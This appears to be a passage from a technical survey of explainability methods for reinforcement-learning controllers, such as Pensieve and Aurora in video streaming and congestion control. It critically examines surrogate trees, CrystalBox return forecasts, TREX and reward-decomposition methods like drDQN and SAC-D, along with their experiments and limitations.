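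Because such rules refer to objects rather than positions, they can work on maps of other sizes. Garrido-Merchán extracted nine rules from a controller on an eight-by-eight grid and tested them on six-by-six and sixteen-by-sixteen grids. The rules' typical returns were 0.947 and 0.988, close to the original controller's, while decision trees based on exact coordinates scored zero.

The advantage disappears when the input is a list of measurements rather than objects. In balancing a pole on a cart, the rules earned less reward than ordinary decision trees in all 15 repetitions. Garrido-Merchán also proves that the number of rules can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. If a controller's decision depends on a sloping boundary, such as a weighted sum of buffer and throughput, rules that test one input at a time have to approximate the slope with steps. With 10 steps per input, four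 inputs can require on the order of 1,000 rules, and Pensieve's 25 inputs would require far too many to be practical.

### Replacing the controller with its surrogate

Meng and colleagues found that including Pensieve's network in a web page added 1,370 kilobytes to the page and 9.36 seconds to its loading time on a 1.2 Mbps connection. Metis's tree added only 0.06 seconds and used much less memory. For AuTO, the tree cut the average time per decision from 62 milliseconds by a factor of nearly 27. Many short data flows finish before AuTO's network can schedule them, so the faster tree could schedule 33% more flows on one set of traffic records.

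These are good reasons to deploy the tree, but an operator who does so has to validate it as a new controller. Meng and colleagues' tests are encouraging, with losses below 0.6% for Pensieve and below 2% for AuTO. However, the Pensieve figure comes from replayed traces, and Pensieve itself did better in its designers' tests than it later did on Puffer. Meng and colleagues call for more research on how well the trees perform in untested conditions.

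Editing a surrogate to perform better makes it disagree more with the controller, so it explains the controller less well. Meng and colleagues added examples of Pensieve's two neglected bitrates to the tree's training set, and the new tree's quality of experience was about 1% higher than the network's. Garrido-Merchán's program has a similar stage, which changes the rules and keeps any change that raises the return. When the controllers' training had stopped early, the edited rules outperformed the original controllers in all 15 repetitions.

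An operator who wants only the explanation can keep the original network in service and study the unedited tree on another computer. If the tree suggests a possible fault in some state, the operator can put that state into the network and check whether the network has the fault too.

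## Experiments with learned predictors of consequences

A surrogate can show which bitrate a controller would choose, but not what the viewer would experience afterwards. Some explanation methods instead train a separate network to predict the results of each action. Saulières groups these methods with others that explain an action by its expected outcomes, which may be future states, rewards or sequences of states and actions.

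### Two states that LIME could not tell apart

CrystalBox forecasts the decomposed return. Patel and colleagues introduce it with the two similar streaming states, where the controller chose medium quality in one and high quality in the other. They ran LIME for both bitrates in each state, which gave four explanations. The top features in all four were the latest chunk sizes, download times and buffer levels, so an operator could not tell why the controller preferred one bitrate or why its choice changed between the states.

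In the state where the controller chose medium quality, CrystalBox predicted that high quality would lead to more stalling and a lower total return. In the other state, it predicted no such stalling and a higher total return for high quality because of the better picture.

This answers the question "why not high?" in terms that an operator cares about. It doesn't show what about the first state made a stall likely, because the forecast contains no information about individual inputs. Patel and colleagues suspect that every explainer based on input features would fail here as LIME did, but they tested only LIME. An experimenter could turn one state into the other, one feature at a time, and note when the controller switches to high quality. That would take only queries to the controller and would show which difference changed its choice. Patel and colleagues suggest using feature-based techniques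 to make the return predictor interpretable.

### How CrystalBox learns to forecast

CrystalBox learns from simulated runs of the finished controller:

1. Replay recorded traces in the simulator with the controller in charge, and record the state, the action and each reward component at every step.
2. Start some of the runs with an exploratory action, one the controller might not have chosen, and then let the controller continue as usual.
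3. For each starting state and action, add up the discounted rewards of each component over the next five steps.
4. Train a network to predict these sums from the state and the action.
5. To explain a decision, give the network the current state and the chosen action, then the same state and an alternative, and compare the forecasts.

The exploratory runs provide evidence about actions that the controller avoids, but the forced actions can distort the returns for earlier decisions. Suppose an experimenter forces a high bitrate at the tenth chunk and the stream stalls at the eleventh. The return for the controller's choice at the ninth chunk should not include that stall, because the controller alone might never have caused it. Patel and colleagues therefore exclude everything from the forced action onwards from the returns for earlier decisions. They also skip five steps between samples,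 because neighbouring states in a run have nearly the same returns.

The network begins with layers that all the components share and then splits into one branch per component. Patel and colleagues scale the returns to lie between 0 and 1, because the raw components can differ by orders of magnitude. The loss for one sample is

$$L = \sum_c w_c\left(G_c - \hat{Q}_c(\phi(s),a)\right)^2$$

where G_c is the return of component *c* in the run, Q̂_c is the network's forecast, and w_c is a weight that determines how much errors in that component count. The term φ(s) is the controller's embedding of the state. After training the whole network, they freeze its shared layers and adjust the branches at a lower learning rate.

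The paper's appendix gives a different loss. There, each branch outputs a mean *m* and a standard deviation σ, and training minimises log σ + (G − m)²/2σ², apart from a constant. This is a scaled squared error if σ is fixed, but if σ can vary, the network also learns how widely outcomes spread around its forecast. An operator could use that spread to tell a reliable forecast from a rough one, but Patel and colleagues' explanations show only the expected returns.

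### How closed the black box is

Patel and colleagues call CrystalBox model-agnostic and say it requires only a simulator with training traces, but the version they describe also uses the controller's embeddings, which help it learn from fewer samples.

The claim is correct for a version that takes the raw state as its input. An operator who could only query the controller could train this version, because recording the runs requires only the controller's actions. That operator would probably need more simulated runs to reach the same accuracy, but Patel and colleagues don't report how many. Their accuracy results therefore support CrystalBox more strongly for operators who can access the network's internals than for those who can't.

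Either way, the controller does not change. Patel and colleagues also tried training the controller and the predictor together, but found no setting that improved either one.

### Comparing the forecasts with sampled futures

An alternative to a learned predictor is to run new simulations whenever someone asks for an explanation. It is hard to choose which future network conditions to simulate, though, because the rest of the live trace doesn't exist yet. Patel and colleagues built two versions of this approach as baselines. One picks training traces uniformly at random. The other groups the traces into clusters, finds the cluster that best matches the network conditions visible in the current state, and picks a trace from it.

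The researchers tested all three methods on maguro, the streaming controller that ran on Puffer, and Aurora, a congestion controller. The streaming traces came from Puffer's logs. The congestion-control traces were synthetic, with throughput, latency, queue size and loss rate drawn from set ranges, so the Aurora tests did not include real connections. For both controllers, the researchers ran the controller on traces held out from training and measured the squared difference between each forecast and the return that followed.

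CrystalBox had the lowest error on all three components for both controllers, for factual actions (the ones the controller chose) as well as counterfactual ones. It was also at least five times as fast as the sampling methods.

Patel and colleagues attribute CrystalBox's advantage to its estimates being unbiased by construction. A more specific reason is that its training examples pair each connection's past with what happened next on that same connection. Suppose 95% of traces are fast and 5% are slow, and a viewer has just had eight slow downloads. Uniform sampling would still continue the stream on a fast trace 95% of the time and predict almost no stalling. In CrystalBox's training data, most states with eight slow downloads lead to more slow downloads, so the network learns to predict them. Matching by cluster recovers part of this information, which is consistent with it being more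 accurate than uniform sampling.

The main streaming comparison used traces on which stalls and quality drops were possible. Across all streaming traces, the methods differed less but ranked in the same order. Most Puffer connections are much faster than the highest bitrate requires, so the controller can keep sending the best picture and any method can predict the result. Patel and colleagues cite a Google study in which more than 93% of YouTube streams never stalled. An average over all traffic would therefore mostly measure performance on decisions that don't need explaining.

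### What the error measures

The "true" return in this test is itself a sample. For a forecast *q* of a single return G,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(G-q)^2\right] = \mathrm{Var}(G) + (Q-q)^2$$

where every term refers to the same state and action. The variance is the same for every method, so with enough samples the method with the lowest mean error is the one closest to Q. But the size of the error doesn't show how close it is.

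In the three-step stream from earlier, high bitrate returns 7.13 without a stall and 3.53 with one. If one trace in four stalls, the mean return is 6.23. A forecast that predicts this mean exactly still has a mean squared error of 2.43, because no single stream returns 6.23. A forecast of 7.13, which ignores stalls, has a mean squared error of 3.24.

Using the median squared error would reverse the ranking of these two forecasts. The forecast that ignores stalls is exactly right for three in four streams, so its median squared error is zero, while the perfect forecast's is 0.81. Patel and colleagues present whole distributions of squared errors, and a reader who looks only at the typical error could prefer a method that never predicts a stall.

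The test also covers only five steps, because Patel and colleagues cut off the held-out returns at the same point as the forecasts. At Pensieve's discount factor of 0.99, the first five steps carry only 4.9% of the total weight in an infinite-horizon return. The test therefore does not penalize a predictor for missing a stall at the seventh chunk. It also does not reveal the simulator's errors in replaying recorded throughput, because they affect the forecasts and the held-out returns alike.

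### Warnings of poor performance

Patel and colleagues turned the forecasts into alerts by setting a threshold for each component. In streaming, for instance, CrystalBox warns of a long stall when the predicted stalling return falls below −0.25, and of poor picture quality when the predicted quality return falls below 0.55. They checked whether the return in the held-out run crossed the same threshold. Recall is the share of actual crossings that an alert predicted, and the false-positive rate is the share of cases without a crossing that set off an alert.

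For the controller's own streaming decisions, CrystalBox detected many of the quality drops and long stalls and raised few false alarms. The sampling methods missed every long stall. They detected large changes in quality better than CrystalBox did, but raised more false alarms. Patel and colleagues report the same general pattern for congestion control.

The results for counterfactual actions were more mixed. CrystalBox still detected many more quality drops and stalls in streaming than the baselines did, but its false-positive rate was about 5% higher. Cluster matching detected far more events than uniform sampling did, especially long stalls. In congestion control, CrystalBox predicted low throughput and high latency well but raised many false alarms about packet loss.

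The sampling methods probably missed the long stalls because they average over mostly fast traces. In the three-step stream, the expected stalling return is −0.9, though one stream in four loses 3.6. An alert with a threshold of −2 would not trigger, even if the forecast of the expected return were perfect. Operators who need warning of a rare but serious event need its probability rather than the average loss.

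The standard deviation described in the appendix could help, but it assumes a normal distribution, which fits stalls badly. With a mean of −0.9 and the correct standard deviation of 1.56, this distribution gives about a 5% chance of a loss greater than 3.5, but the true chance is 25%. It also gives a 28% chance that stalling improves the score, which is impossible.

False alarms matter more when the events are rare. Suppose a long stall follows one decision in a hundred, and an alert catches 90% of the stalls with a false-positive rate of 5%. Out of 10,000 decisions, 90 alerts would be correct and 495 would be false, so only about 15% of the alerts would be correct. That rate is easier to accept if an alert just saves the state for later study than if it interrupts an engineer.

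### Tuning the penalty for stalling

Patel and colleagues also use CrystalBox to choose the weights in the reward. They imagine an operator whose controller lowers the bitrate even when conditions look good. The operator uses CrystalBox to compare each drop with a "steady" action that keeps the last bitrate, and notes which reward component differs most between the two forecasts.

With a stalling weight of 100, stalling was the dominant component most often. The operator concludes that the penalty is too high and tries 25 and then 10. At these weights, the controllers lowered the bitrate less often in such states, and stalling was dominant less often.

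Part of that change is arithmetic. Suppose that lowering the bitrate avoids an average of 0.02 seconds of stalling and reduces picture quality by 1 point. At a stalling weight of 100, the stalling difference is 2 points, so stalling dominates. At a weight of 25, it is 0.5 points, so quality dominates, even though the forecast in seconds is the same. Quality is also a reason against lowering the bitrate, so an operator should look at the sign of each difference as well as its size. The operator would also learn more from a chart in seconds of stalling than from one in weighted points.

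The smaller number of drops is better evidence, because it reflects a change in behaviour. But the results don't include how much more the streams stalled at the lower weights, and a controller that ignored stalling would also drop the bitrate less often. CrystalBox helped find a likely cause of the unwanted drops, but choosing the new weight still requires testing the retrained controller.

### Which rewards can be forecast this way

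CrystalBox requires a reward that is a sum of meaningful parts. Designers of controllers for computer systems usually build the reward this way, combining measures such as throughput, latency and loss. Sometimes these parts are hard to identify in the code. *TalkToAgent* (2025) gives a language model the Python code of a controller's reward function and a description of the system, then prompts it to write a new function that returns each component separately, with a short name for each.

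An operator can check the arithmetic of such a split by running both functions on recorded steps and comparing the totals. The names need a separate check, because if the model labelled a penalty for changing the bitrate as "stalling", the totals would still match but every explanation would be misleading.

CrystalBox also works best with a dense reward, one that is informative at every step. A chess program rewarded only at the end of the game would have a five-step return of zero in almost every position. Extending the sum to the end of the game would include the result, but also the randomness of every later move. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that sparse rewards could make the forecasts too variable to learn easily.

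### A correct forecast and the controller's reason

Patel and colleagues' experiment doesn't show that the expected stalling penalty steers the controller towards medium quality, although they describe it that way. A hand-written controller could choose medium whenever the last download took more than two seconds, without making a forecast and without any reference to stalls in its code. If slow downloads tend to precede stalls, CrystalBox would still predict more stalling for high quality and give the same explanation for this controller's choice.

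Yau and colleagues cite an estimate that about 70% of everyday explanations of behaviour refer to intentions. Operators may well similarly read a chart of predicted stalls as showing the controller's purpose, unless its label makes clear that it shows consequences.

No operators took part in the CrystalBox study. Patel and colleagues interpreted the charts themselves and played the operator's role in tuning the reward. Their results are good evidence that the network can forecast sampled returns, but do not show whether the forecasts help anyone else understand or manage the controller.

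### Forecasting one step at a time

A decomposed return shows how much stalling to expect but not when it will happen. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, Ruggeri and colleagues predict a separate outcome for each future step. The outcome can be a reward or the probability of an event, such as a taxi picking up its passenger four steps from now.

The method learns running totals first. Let F_h(s, a) be the expected number of times an event happens in the first *h* steps after taking action *a* in state *s*, with F_0 equal to zero. After each observed step from *s* to *s′*, the update is

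$$F_h(s,a) \leftarrow F_h(s,a) + \alpha\left[e + F_{h-1}(s',a') - F_h(s,a)\right]$$

where α is the learning rate, *e* is 1 if the event happened in this step and 0 if not, and *a′* is the action that the controller would choose in *s′*. The expected number of pickups in five steps is thus the number in the first step plus the expected number in the remaining four. Subtracting one total from the next, F_{h+1} − F_h, gives the probability of the event exactly *h* steps after the first action.

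Because the update takes *a′* from the controller, it can learn from steps whose actions the controller did not choose. CrystalBox needs runs that the controller continues for five steps, whereas this method can use separate steps from any source that covers the actions of interest. Ruggeri and colleagues write that the step-by-step probabilities cannot be learned directly from such data, which is why they work from totals. But the same kind of update would learn those probabilities directly, because the probability of a pickup in five steps is the average probability of a pickup in four steps from the next state.

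The researchers tested the method on a taxi game in which each move uses one unit of fuel and has a 10% chance of failing because of traffic. The taxi earns 10 points for picking up the passenger and 20 for the delivery, and loses 100 if it runs out of fuel. They trained a near-optimal controller on 500,000 steps, then trained a predictor for each of six events on five million steps, with a horizon of 30.

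The first example again compares two nearly identical states. With 10 units of fuel, the predictors gave a high probability of a pickup at steps 4 to 5 and a delivery at steps 9 to 10. With 9 units, they predicted that the taxi would refuel between steps 4 and 12 and pick up the passenger at step 18 or later. An operator can therefore see that one unit of fuel changes the controller's whole route. The forecast for 10 units also included some chance of refuelling, because the taxi turns back if it meets traffic early on.

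In another state, the controller drove south instead of east. Going south led to a quick pickup and delivery but carried a probability of about 0.5 of running out of fuel at step 6. Going east meant refuelling first. The risk of running out was similar on both routes but came at different times, and the controller chose south because that route was shorter. A single total for each action would not have shown this. A designer who thought the risk too high could raise the penalty for failure.

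### Small average errors and large exceptions

The taxi game is small enough to calculate every probability exactly, so Ruggeri and colleagues could compare their predictions with the true values instead of sampled returns. They did this for all the states that the controller visited in 10,000 games, and repeated the experiment ten times. The table gives the errors in percentage points. The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error.

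| Event | Typical error, chosen action | Typical error, other actions | Largest error, chosen action | Largest error, other actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 1.4 | 1.0 | 12 | 44 |
| Pickup | 1.0 | 1.0 | 18 | 21 |
| Refuelling | 0.7 | 1.3 | 23 | 21 |
| Running out of fuel | 0.2 | 0.3 | 17 | 34 |
| Traffic | 1.6 | 1.6 | 28 | 48 |
| Moving | 2.2 | 2.4 | 28 | 78 |

Ruggeri and colleagues conclude that the explanations are reliable and trustworthy. The typical errors are low, which supports this, but they are low partly because most events have a probability near zero at most steps. A predictor that always gave zero for running out of fuel would also be right most of the time. The largest errors show that a particular explanation can be badly wrong. Explaining why the controller didn't choose an action depends on predicting what that action would have led to. For these actions, the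 predicted chance of running out of fuel was off by as much as 34 points, enough to make a safe alternative look dangerous.

The errors were mostly underestimates, since all the totals started at zero and an error at a short horizon carries over to longer ones. Ruggeri and colleagues labelled the missing probability "terminated/unknown" in their charts, so readers can at least see that this probability may not mean the game has ended. They propose adding confidence intervals in future work.

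Applying the method to streaming would be harder. The taxi game on a five-by-five grid has only about 1,050 combinations of position, fuel and passenger, so a table can hold a separate entry for each. The method's proof of convergence assumes such a table, but a streaming state would require a neural network. The update also assumes that the state contains everything relevant to the future. If two connections look alike now but one is about to slow down, the update mixes their futures at every step. CrystalBox's training runs each follow one recorded connection, so they preserve such differences for as long as the run lasts. The taxi game has no such hidden conditions, so it cannot show how much the problem matters.

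### Removing a behaviour from a copy

Both predictors start from one decision, whereas *TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) starts from stretches of behaviour and examines what each contributes to a controller's objectives. Its controllers steer simulated robots and take a preference among objectives as input, such as equal weight on speed and saving energy.

For each preference, TREX runs the controller for 25 episodes of up to 500 steps, with 5% random actions, and cuts the recordings into overlapping segments of 20 steps. It uses the controller's network to turn each segment into an embedding, then clusters the embeddings. Next it trains a smaller copy of the controller on all the segments, and more such copies, each trained with one cluster left out. If leaving out a cluster makes the copy faster but less energy-efficient, TREX infers that the behaviour in that cluster saved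 energy but reduced speed.

The clearest results came from HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, with equal weight on both objectives.

| Segments used to train the copy | Speed return | Energy-saving return |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,781 | 2,129 |
| All except cluster 0 | 2,387 (+34%) | 1,813 (−15%) |
| All except cluster 1 | 2,206 (+24%) | 2,004 (−6%) |
| All except cluster 2 | 1,273 (−29%) | 2,360 (+11%) |

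Videos of typical segments agree with the figures. In cluster 0 the robot takes small, slow hops, while its strides in the other two are longer and faster. One passage in the paper's discussion contradicts both the figures and the videos by reversing the effect of removing cluster 0. But when speed had three-quarters of the weight, removing any one cluster made little difference, perhaps because the remaining segments contained similar behaviour.

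One check used a four-legged robot rewarded for moving in two directions. With most of the weight on moving north, leaving out the segments in which it ran north cut the return for moving north by 61%. Leaving out segments in which it stood still changed both returns by less than 1%.

Rajapakse and colleagues rank the clusters by how far their removal shifts the balance between the objectives:

$$\left|w_1\Delta R_1 - w_2\Delta R_2\right|$$

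Here *w* is the preference weight and ΔR is the relative fall in each return. The formula does not count a cluster that harms both objectives equally, because an equal fall might only mean that the copy had too little training data. The scores are not comparable across robots because the published figures include the weights for every robot except HalfCheetah.

TREX's weak point is that the copy may not match the original controller. With three-quarters of the weight on saving energy, the original controller of a swimming robot had a speed return of 51, but the copy trained on all the segments reached 70. Leaving out one of the clusters reduced this to 50. TREX counts that as a 28% loss caused by the missing behaviour, although it brought the copy back to almost the original's speed. The copying error was about as large as the effect TREX is meant to measure. The published tables also give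 only one result for each copy, without the variation between training runs, and there is no comparison with copies trained without the same number of randomly chosen segments.

TREX leaves the original controller unchanged, but it needs a simulator, embeddings from the controller or another network, and a new copy of the controller for every cluster. The three preferences for HalfCheetah required 15 copies. TREX explains recurring behaviour under a given preference rather than a single decision, so an operator could not use it to find out why a stream has just dropped to a lower bitrate.

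## Trials of explainers that change the agent

CrystalBox and TREX both start from an already trained controller. A designer who can change the training can instead make the agent estimate each consequence separately and choose its actions from those estimates. The explanation then consists of the numbers that produced the decision. Patel and colleagues decided against this for CrystalBox because it alters the agent, and network operators cannot tolerate a loss of performance. Experiments testing whether such a loss occurs have had mixed results so far.

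### One Q-function for each reward component

In 2019, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, changed Q-learning so that the agent keeps a separate Q-function for each reward component, adds them up for every available action and takes the action with the highest sum. After a step from state *s* to *s′*, it moves each component's estimate towards

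$$r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s', a^+), \qquad a^+ = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_c Q_c(s', a')$$

All the components use the same next action, a⁺, the one the agent as a whole prefers. In an earlier method, HRA, each component uses the next action it rates highest, so the components do not all come from the same policy. Another earlier method, drSARSA, uses the action the agent takes next in training, even if that action is random exploration. Its estimates therefore describe an agent that still explores, although the finished agent doesn't.

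Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that their method, drQ, converges to the best policy and to the correct Q-function for each component. The sum of the components follows the ordinary Q-learning update, so the standard proof covers it. Convergence is harder to prove for the individual components because a⁺ can change whenever the sum changes, so they have no fixed target early in training. The proof shows that their targets become fixed after a finite number of updates. This proof applies to the tabular version of drQ, not to drDQN, the neural-network version.

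The method needs a simulator that reports each reward component, not just the total, and training code that stores and learns from all of them. The first requirement is often easy to meet because many simulators already calculate the components before adding them up. The second requirement rules out the method for anyone who has only a finished controller.

### The smallest sufficient set of reasons

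Juozapaitis and colleagues explain why the agent prefers one action to another by subtracting the second action's components from the first's. Positive differences are reasons for the first action, and negative differences are reasons against it. An operator can read three differences quickly, but the agent that OpenAI trained to play the video game *Dota 2* had more than ten reward types.

For such cases they define a minimal sufficient explanation, which has two parts. The first is the smallest set of positive reasons that outweighs all the negative ones. A program can find it by adding the positive reasons, largest first, until their sum is large enough. The second is the smallest set of negative reasons that would outweigh the first part if its weakest reason were removed. This shows why none of the reasons in the first part can be left out.

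Suppose a streaming controller with five reward components prefers medium bitrate to high.

| Component | Advantage of medium over high |
|---|---|
| Stalling | +4 |
| Quality change | +3 |
| Data charges | +1 |
| Picture quality | −5 |
| Unused capacity | −1 |

The drawbacks add up to 6. Avoiding stalls doesn't outweigh them alone, but avoiding both stalls and quality changes scores 7, so data charges can be left out. Quality changes can't be left out too, because the loss of picture quality alone outweighs the 4 points for avoiding stalls. The operator therefore reads three reasons instead of five: medium avoids stalls and quality changes, and both are needed to make up for the worse picture.

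### Tests on a grid and a lunar lander

Juozapaitis and colleagues first tested the methods on a small grid with cliffs, a monster, gold and treasure, where they could calculate the correct Q-value of every component. Both drDQN and the neural version of drSARSA learned the best route, and their final estimates were almost exactly right. HRA did not learn the best route, and its estimates were inaccurate. In the cell directly below a treasure chest, it kept moving right into a wall until the game ended.

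The separate components showed that HRA's gold estimate was based on the agent later fetching gold from among the cliffs, while its treasure estimate was based on the agent taking the treasure. Taking the treasure ends the game, which rules out collecting the gold afterwards, so moving into the wall appeared to keep both rewards available.

The second test was Lunar Lander, in which the agent lands a simulated spacecraft by firing one of three engines or none. Four of the reward's eight components were shaping rewards (such as a penalty for high speed), which a designer adds to guide learning. The drDQN agent learned to land safely, but Juozapaitis and colleagues were surprised to find that the shaping rewards determined almost all its decisions. Even close to the ground, the penalty for crashing had hardly any effect on its choice. A designer would want to know this, because shaping rewards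 are only a means to a safe landing.

The components also revealed that the HRA agent gave large positive values to some penalties, which can never be positive. The researchers traced this error to the Adam optimizer, which produced small positive values early in training. These grew because each estimate feeds into later targets. In a single Q-value, the other components could have hidden the error.

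These tests leave open whether decomposition makes an agent perform worse, because the researchers did not train an ordinary agent for comparison.

### A flight controller with three goals

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Flight Control through Reward Decomposition* (Lemos, 2022) made this comparison on a simulated Cessna Citation 500, a small business jet. The controller decides 20 times a second how to move the elevator, the tail surface that pitches the nose up or down. The three reward components are for following a reference pitch angle, keeping passengers comfortable and staying above 1,900 metres. Comfort requires the load factor, the force on the passengers as a multiple of gravity, to stay between 0.7 and 1.3. Because drDQN has to compare a finite list of actions, each decision either leaves the elevator where it is or moves it by 0.1 degrees in either direction.

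Lemos trained 25 controllers with drDQN and 25 with ordinary DQN, which uses a single Q-value for each action. The drDQN controllers fell behind in the middle of training, but both groups ended with about the same average reward. Training with drDQN took almost three times as long because it used a separate network for each component. Sharing the first layers between components, an option that Juozapaitis and colleagues mention, would probably reduce the training time.

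In one test, the reference angle required the aircraft to descend below its altitude limit. Two seconds before the controller pulled up, the altitude component already favoured pulling up, but the tracking component outweighed it. At 20.6 seconds the altitude component became larger than the tracking component, and the aircraft began to level off. With only three components, minimal sufficient explanations saved the reader little effort. Lemos instead counted how often each component appeared in these explanations over a stretch of flight, summarising hundreds of decisions in one chart.

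The most useful explanation concerned a mistake twelve seconds into another test, when the aircraft drifted slightly from the reference angle. The load factor was close to 1, well within its limits, yet the comfort component determined the controller's choice. Lemos concluded that the controller had misjudged how its actions would affect comfort. The DQN controllers drifted in the same way, but their single Q-values did not show the cause.

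CrystalBox might well have failed to reveal this error, because it forecasts what will happen rather than showing what the controller predicts, and the passengers' comfort was not at risk.

The results come from a simplified model that is accurate only near steady flight, and no pilots assessed the explanations. Some explanations were also odd because the altitude component favoured descending towards the altitude limit when the aircraft was far above it, although that component was rarely large enough to affect the decision.

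### Training CrystalBox together with the controller

Patel and colleagues had less success when they trained a congestion controller and CrystalBox's predictor at the same time. Training minimised a weighted sum of two losses:

$$L = L_{\text{policy}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{predictor}}$$

The trials used values between 0.01 and 0.5 for λ, which sets the balance between the policy loss and the predictor's loss. When the policy loss had more weight, the controller performed nearly as well as one trained without a predictor, but the predictor became less accurate. Giving the predictor's loss more weight made the controller worse and did not improve the predictor.

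They hypothesize that variance is the cause. Sampled returns vary widely even when the controller is fixed, so the predictor needs many of them. If the controller is still learning, the expected returns also change, and earlier samples no longer reflect the current policy.

This explains why the predictor was poor, but it doesn't fully explain why the controller got worse. A likely reason is that the predictor's noisy gradients also update the layers the two share. Training both together while blocking the predictor's gradients from the shared layers would test this. If the controller then performed normally, the sharing would be the cause.

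Patel and colleagues tried joint training on one task, with one way of combining the losses and without changing the controller's other training settings. The result supports their conclusion that devising a joint method is far from simple, but it does not show that every such method would fail. In CrystalBox, joint training makes the network also learn a predictor that plays no part in choosing actions, whereas in drDQN the component estimates replace a Q-function that the agent needs anyway.

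### Decomposition with continuous actions

Patel and colleagues also object that reward decomposition was designed for Q-learning, which cannot handle continuous actions such as Aurora's rate changes. That limit applies to drDQN but not to reward decomposition in general. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* applies decomposition to soft actor-critic (SAC), in which an actor network outputs a continuous action directly, without listing the possible actions, and two critic networks estimate that action's Q-value. In the decomposed version, SAC-D, each critic has one output per reward component, and the actor learns from the sum of these outputs.

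The simplest version of SAC-D performed significantly worse than SAC across eight simulated tasks, partly because of how it combined the two critics' estimates. SAC uses the lower estimate because Q-values tend to be too high, and the simple version did this for each component separately. For example, if one critic estimates two components at 5 and 1 and the other estimates them at 3 and 4, their totals are 6 and 7, but the separate minimums add up to only 4. The corrected version takes both numbers from the critic with the lower total, which gives 5 and 1.

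The researchers also added CAGrad, a method that reweights the components' gradients when they would change the shared network in conflicting ways. With both changes, SAC-D scored slightly higher than SAC overall, though its scores varied more. The comparison used ten training runs per task and kept the settings that other researchers had chosen for SAC.

On a simulated four-legged robot task, SAC-D with only the first correction, without CAGrad, did much worse than SAC. The robot's runs rarely ended early, so the critics had few early endings to learn from and made very large errors on them. An early ending cuts off every future reward and cost at once. In SAC's single total, the lost rewards and saved costs may partly cancel out. Removing early endings from the task eliminated most of the gap between SAC-D and SAC.

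CAGrad slows training. On an obstacle course for a two-legged robot, SAC completed 174 training steps per second, SAC-D completed 142, and SAC-D with CAGrad completed 26. The last version performed best, but each of its training steps took nearly seven times as long as one of SAC's.

Continuous actions also require a different kind of explanation, since there is no short list of alternatives to compare. The researchers define the influence of component *i* as the change in the actor's next training step if that component were missing:

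$$I_i = \lambda\,\big\lVert \nabla_a Q - \nabla_a Q_{\neg i} \big\rVert$$

Here λ is a step size, and Q_{¬i} is the sum of all the other components. Q minus Q_{¬i} is component *i* itself, so the component's influence is how steeply it rises or falls as the action changes. A component can be large and have no influence. For example, if a sender's throughput would be the same at any rate near the current one, even a large throughput reward has no influence on the choice of rate.

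In one run on the obstacle course, the reward for moving forward had more influence than the penalty for falling except at two points. At the first, the robot was about to fall into a pit. At the second, it was stuck in front of an obstacle and stood still instead of risking a fall.

Comparing each component's forecast with what happened can also reveal missing inputs. In Lunar Lander, the forecast of the landing reward stopped rising after touchdown. The simulator waits many steps before it gives this reward, and the agent's inputs did not change during that time, so the agent could not tell how much longer the wait would last. After the researchers added the time since the craft had stopped moving as an input, the forecast's typical error near the end of a landing fell from 5.61 to 1.05.

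An engineer could in principle train a congestion controller such as Aurora this way, because its reward is already a sum of throughput, latency and loss. Pensieve would need a different critic, because its current one estimates the value of a state rather than of each action. The researchers add that the link between forecasts and decisions is weaker in algorithms that train the actor on observed returns.

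### Retraining game agents to forecast each reward

In *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) split the Q-value by time. Their network outputs the expected reward at each of the next N steps, plus one number for all reward after that. In their example, a drone can fly down to collect four coins one after another, or up to a treasure chest worth as much as all four. At a discount factor of 0.95, the two options have similar Q-values, but the predicted rewards differ in size and timing.

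| Direction | Now | 1 step ahead | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |

Ruggeri and colleagues' predictors for the taxi game also forecast one step at a time, but they do not change the controller. In the method described here, by contrast, the agent adds up the forecasts to choose its action. The network learns each forecast from the next state's discounted forecast for one step fewer. Training the network on the sum alone did not produce correct forecasts, which is unsurprising because many different sets of numbers have the same sum.

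Each new agent learned from a teacher, a published DQN agent for one of three Atari games. It first trained for a million steps on the teacher's recorded experience, with an extra loss that rewarded it for imitating the teacher's choices. It then trained for four million steps of live play. Across the settings tried, with three training runs each, the new agents came close to their teachers' scores. The table gives the scores for one run with 25 forecast steps.

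| Game | Original agent | Retrained agent |
|---|---|---|
| *Breakout* | 386.9 | 399.0 |
| *Space Invaders* | 1,324 | 1,444 |
| *Ms. Pac-Man* | 2,433 | 2,756 |

The gains of 3 to 13% could come from extra training rather than forecasting, because the new agents had millions of extra training steps and were not compared with an ordinary agent given the same extra training. The results do suggest that an agent can forecast each reward without playing worse. Training was about 10% slower than for ordinary DQN and took around seven hours on one graphics processor.

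In *Space Invaders*, one retrained agent's forecasts had sharp peaks 6 and 15 steps ahead, when its next two shots were expected to hit, and broader peaks for later shots, whose timing was less certain. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, Towers and colleagues compared the forecasts for firing and doing nothing. Firing brought a reward slightly sooner, but the forecasts were the same after that, so the choice affected when the agent scored but not how much.

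They also made a separate Grad-CAM map for each forecast in *Breakout*. The ball was brightest on the map for the next step, and the bricks mattered more for the reward 40 steps ahead. The maps suggest a plausible hypothesis about the agent, but it needs the kind of test that Atrey and colleagues applied to earlier saliency maps.

An operator should not read these forecasts as the original agent's expectations. The teacher has only a single Q-value for each action, so the individual forecasts cannot be checked against it. Even if the new network's total matches the teacher's, it may come from different expected rewards.

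### A concept layer in a self-driving planner

An explainer can change much less of the network. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) worked with a planner trained on 80 hours of expert human driving. The planner generates several possible paths for the car, converts each into an embedding, and uses a final layer to score how closely the path resembles human driving. The car follows the path with the highest score.

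Their method, CW-Net, replaces only that final layer. A new classifier estimates the probability of concepts such as "close to cyclist" or "approaching stopped vehicle", and a new scoring layer calculates each path's score from the classifier's output alone. The researchers froze the rest of the network, trained the classifier on labelled driving scenes, and trained the scoring layer to choose the same paths as the original planner.

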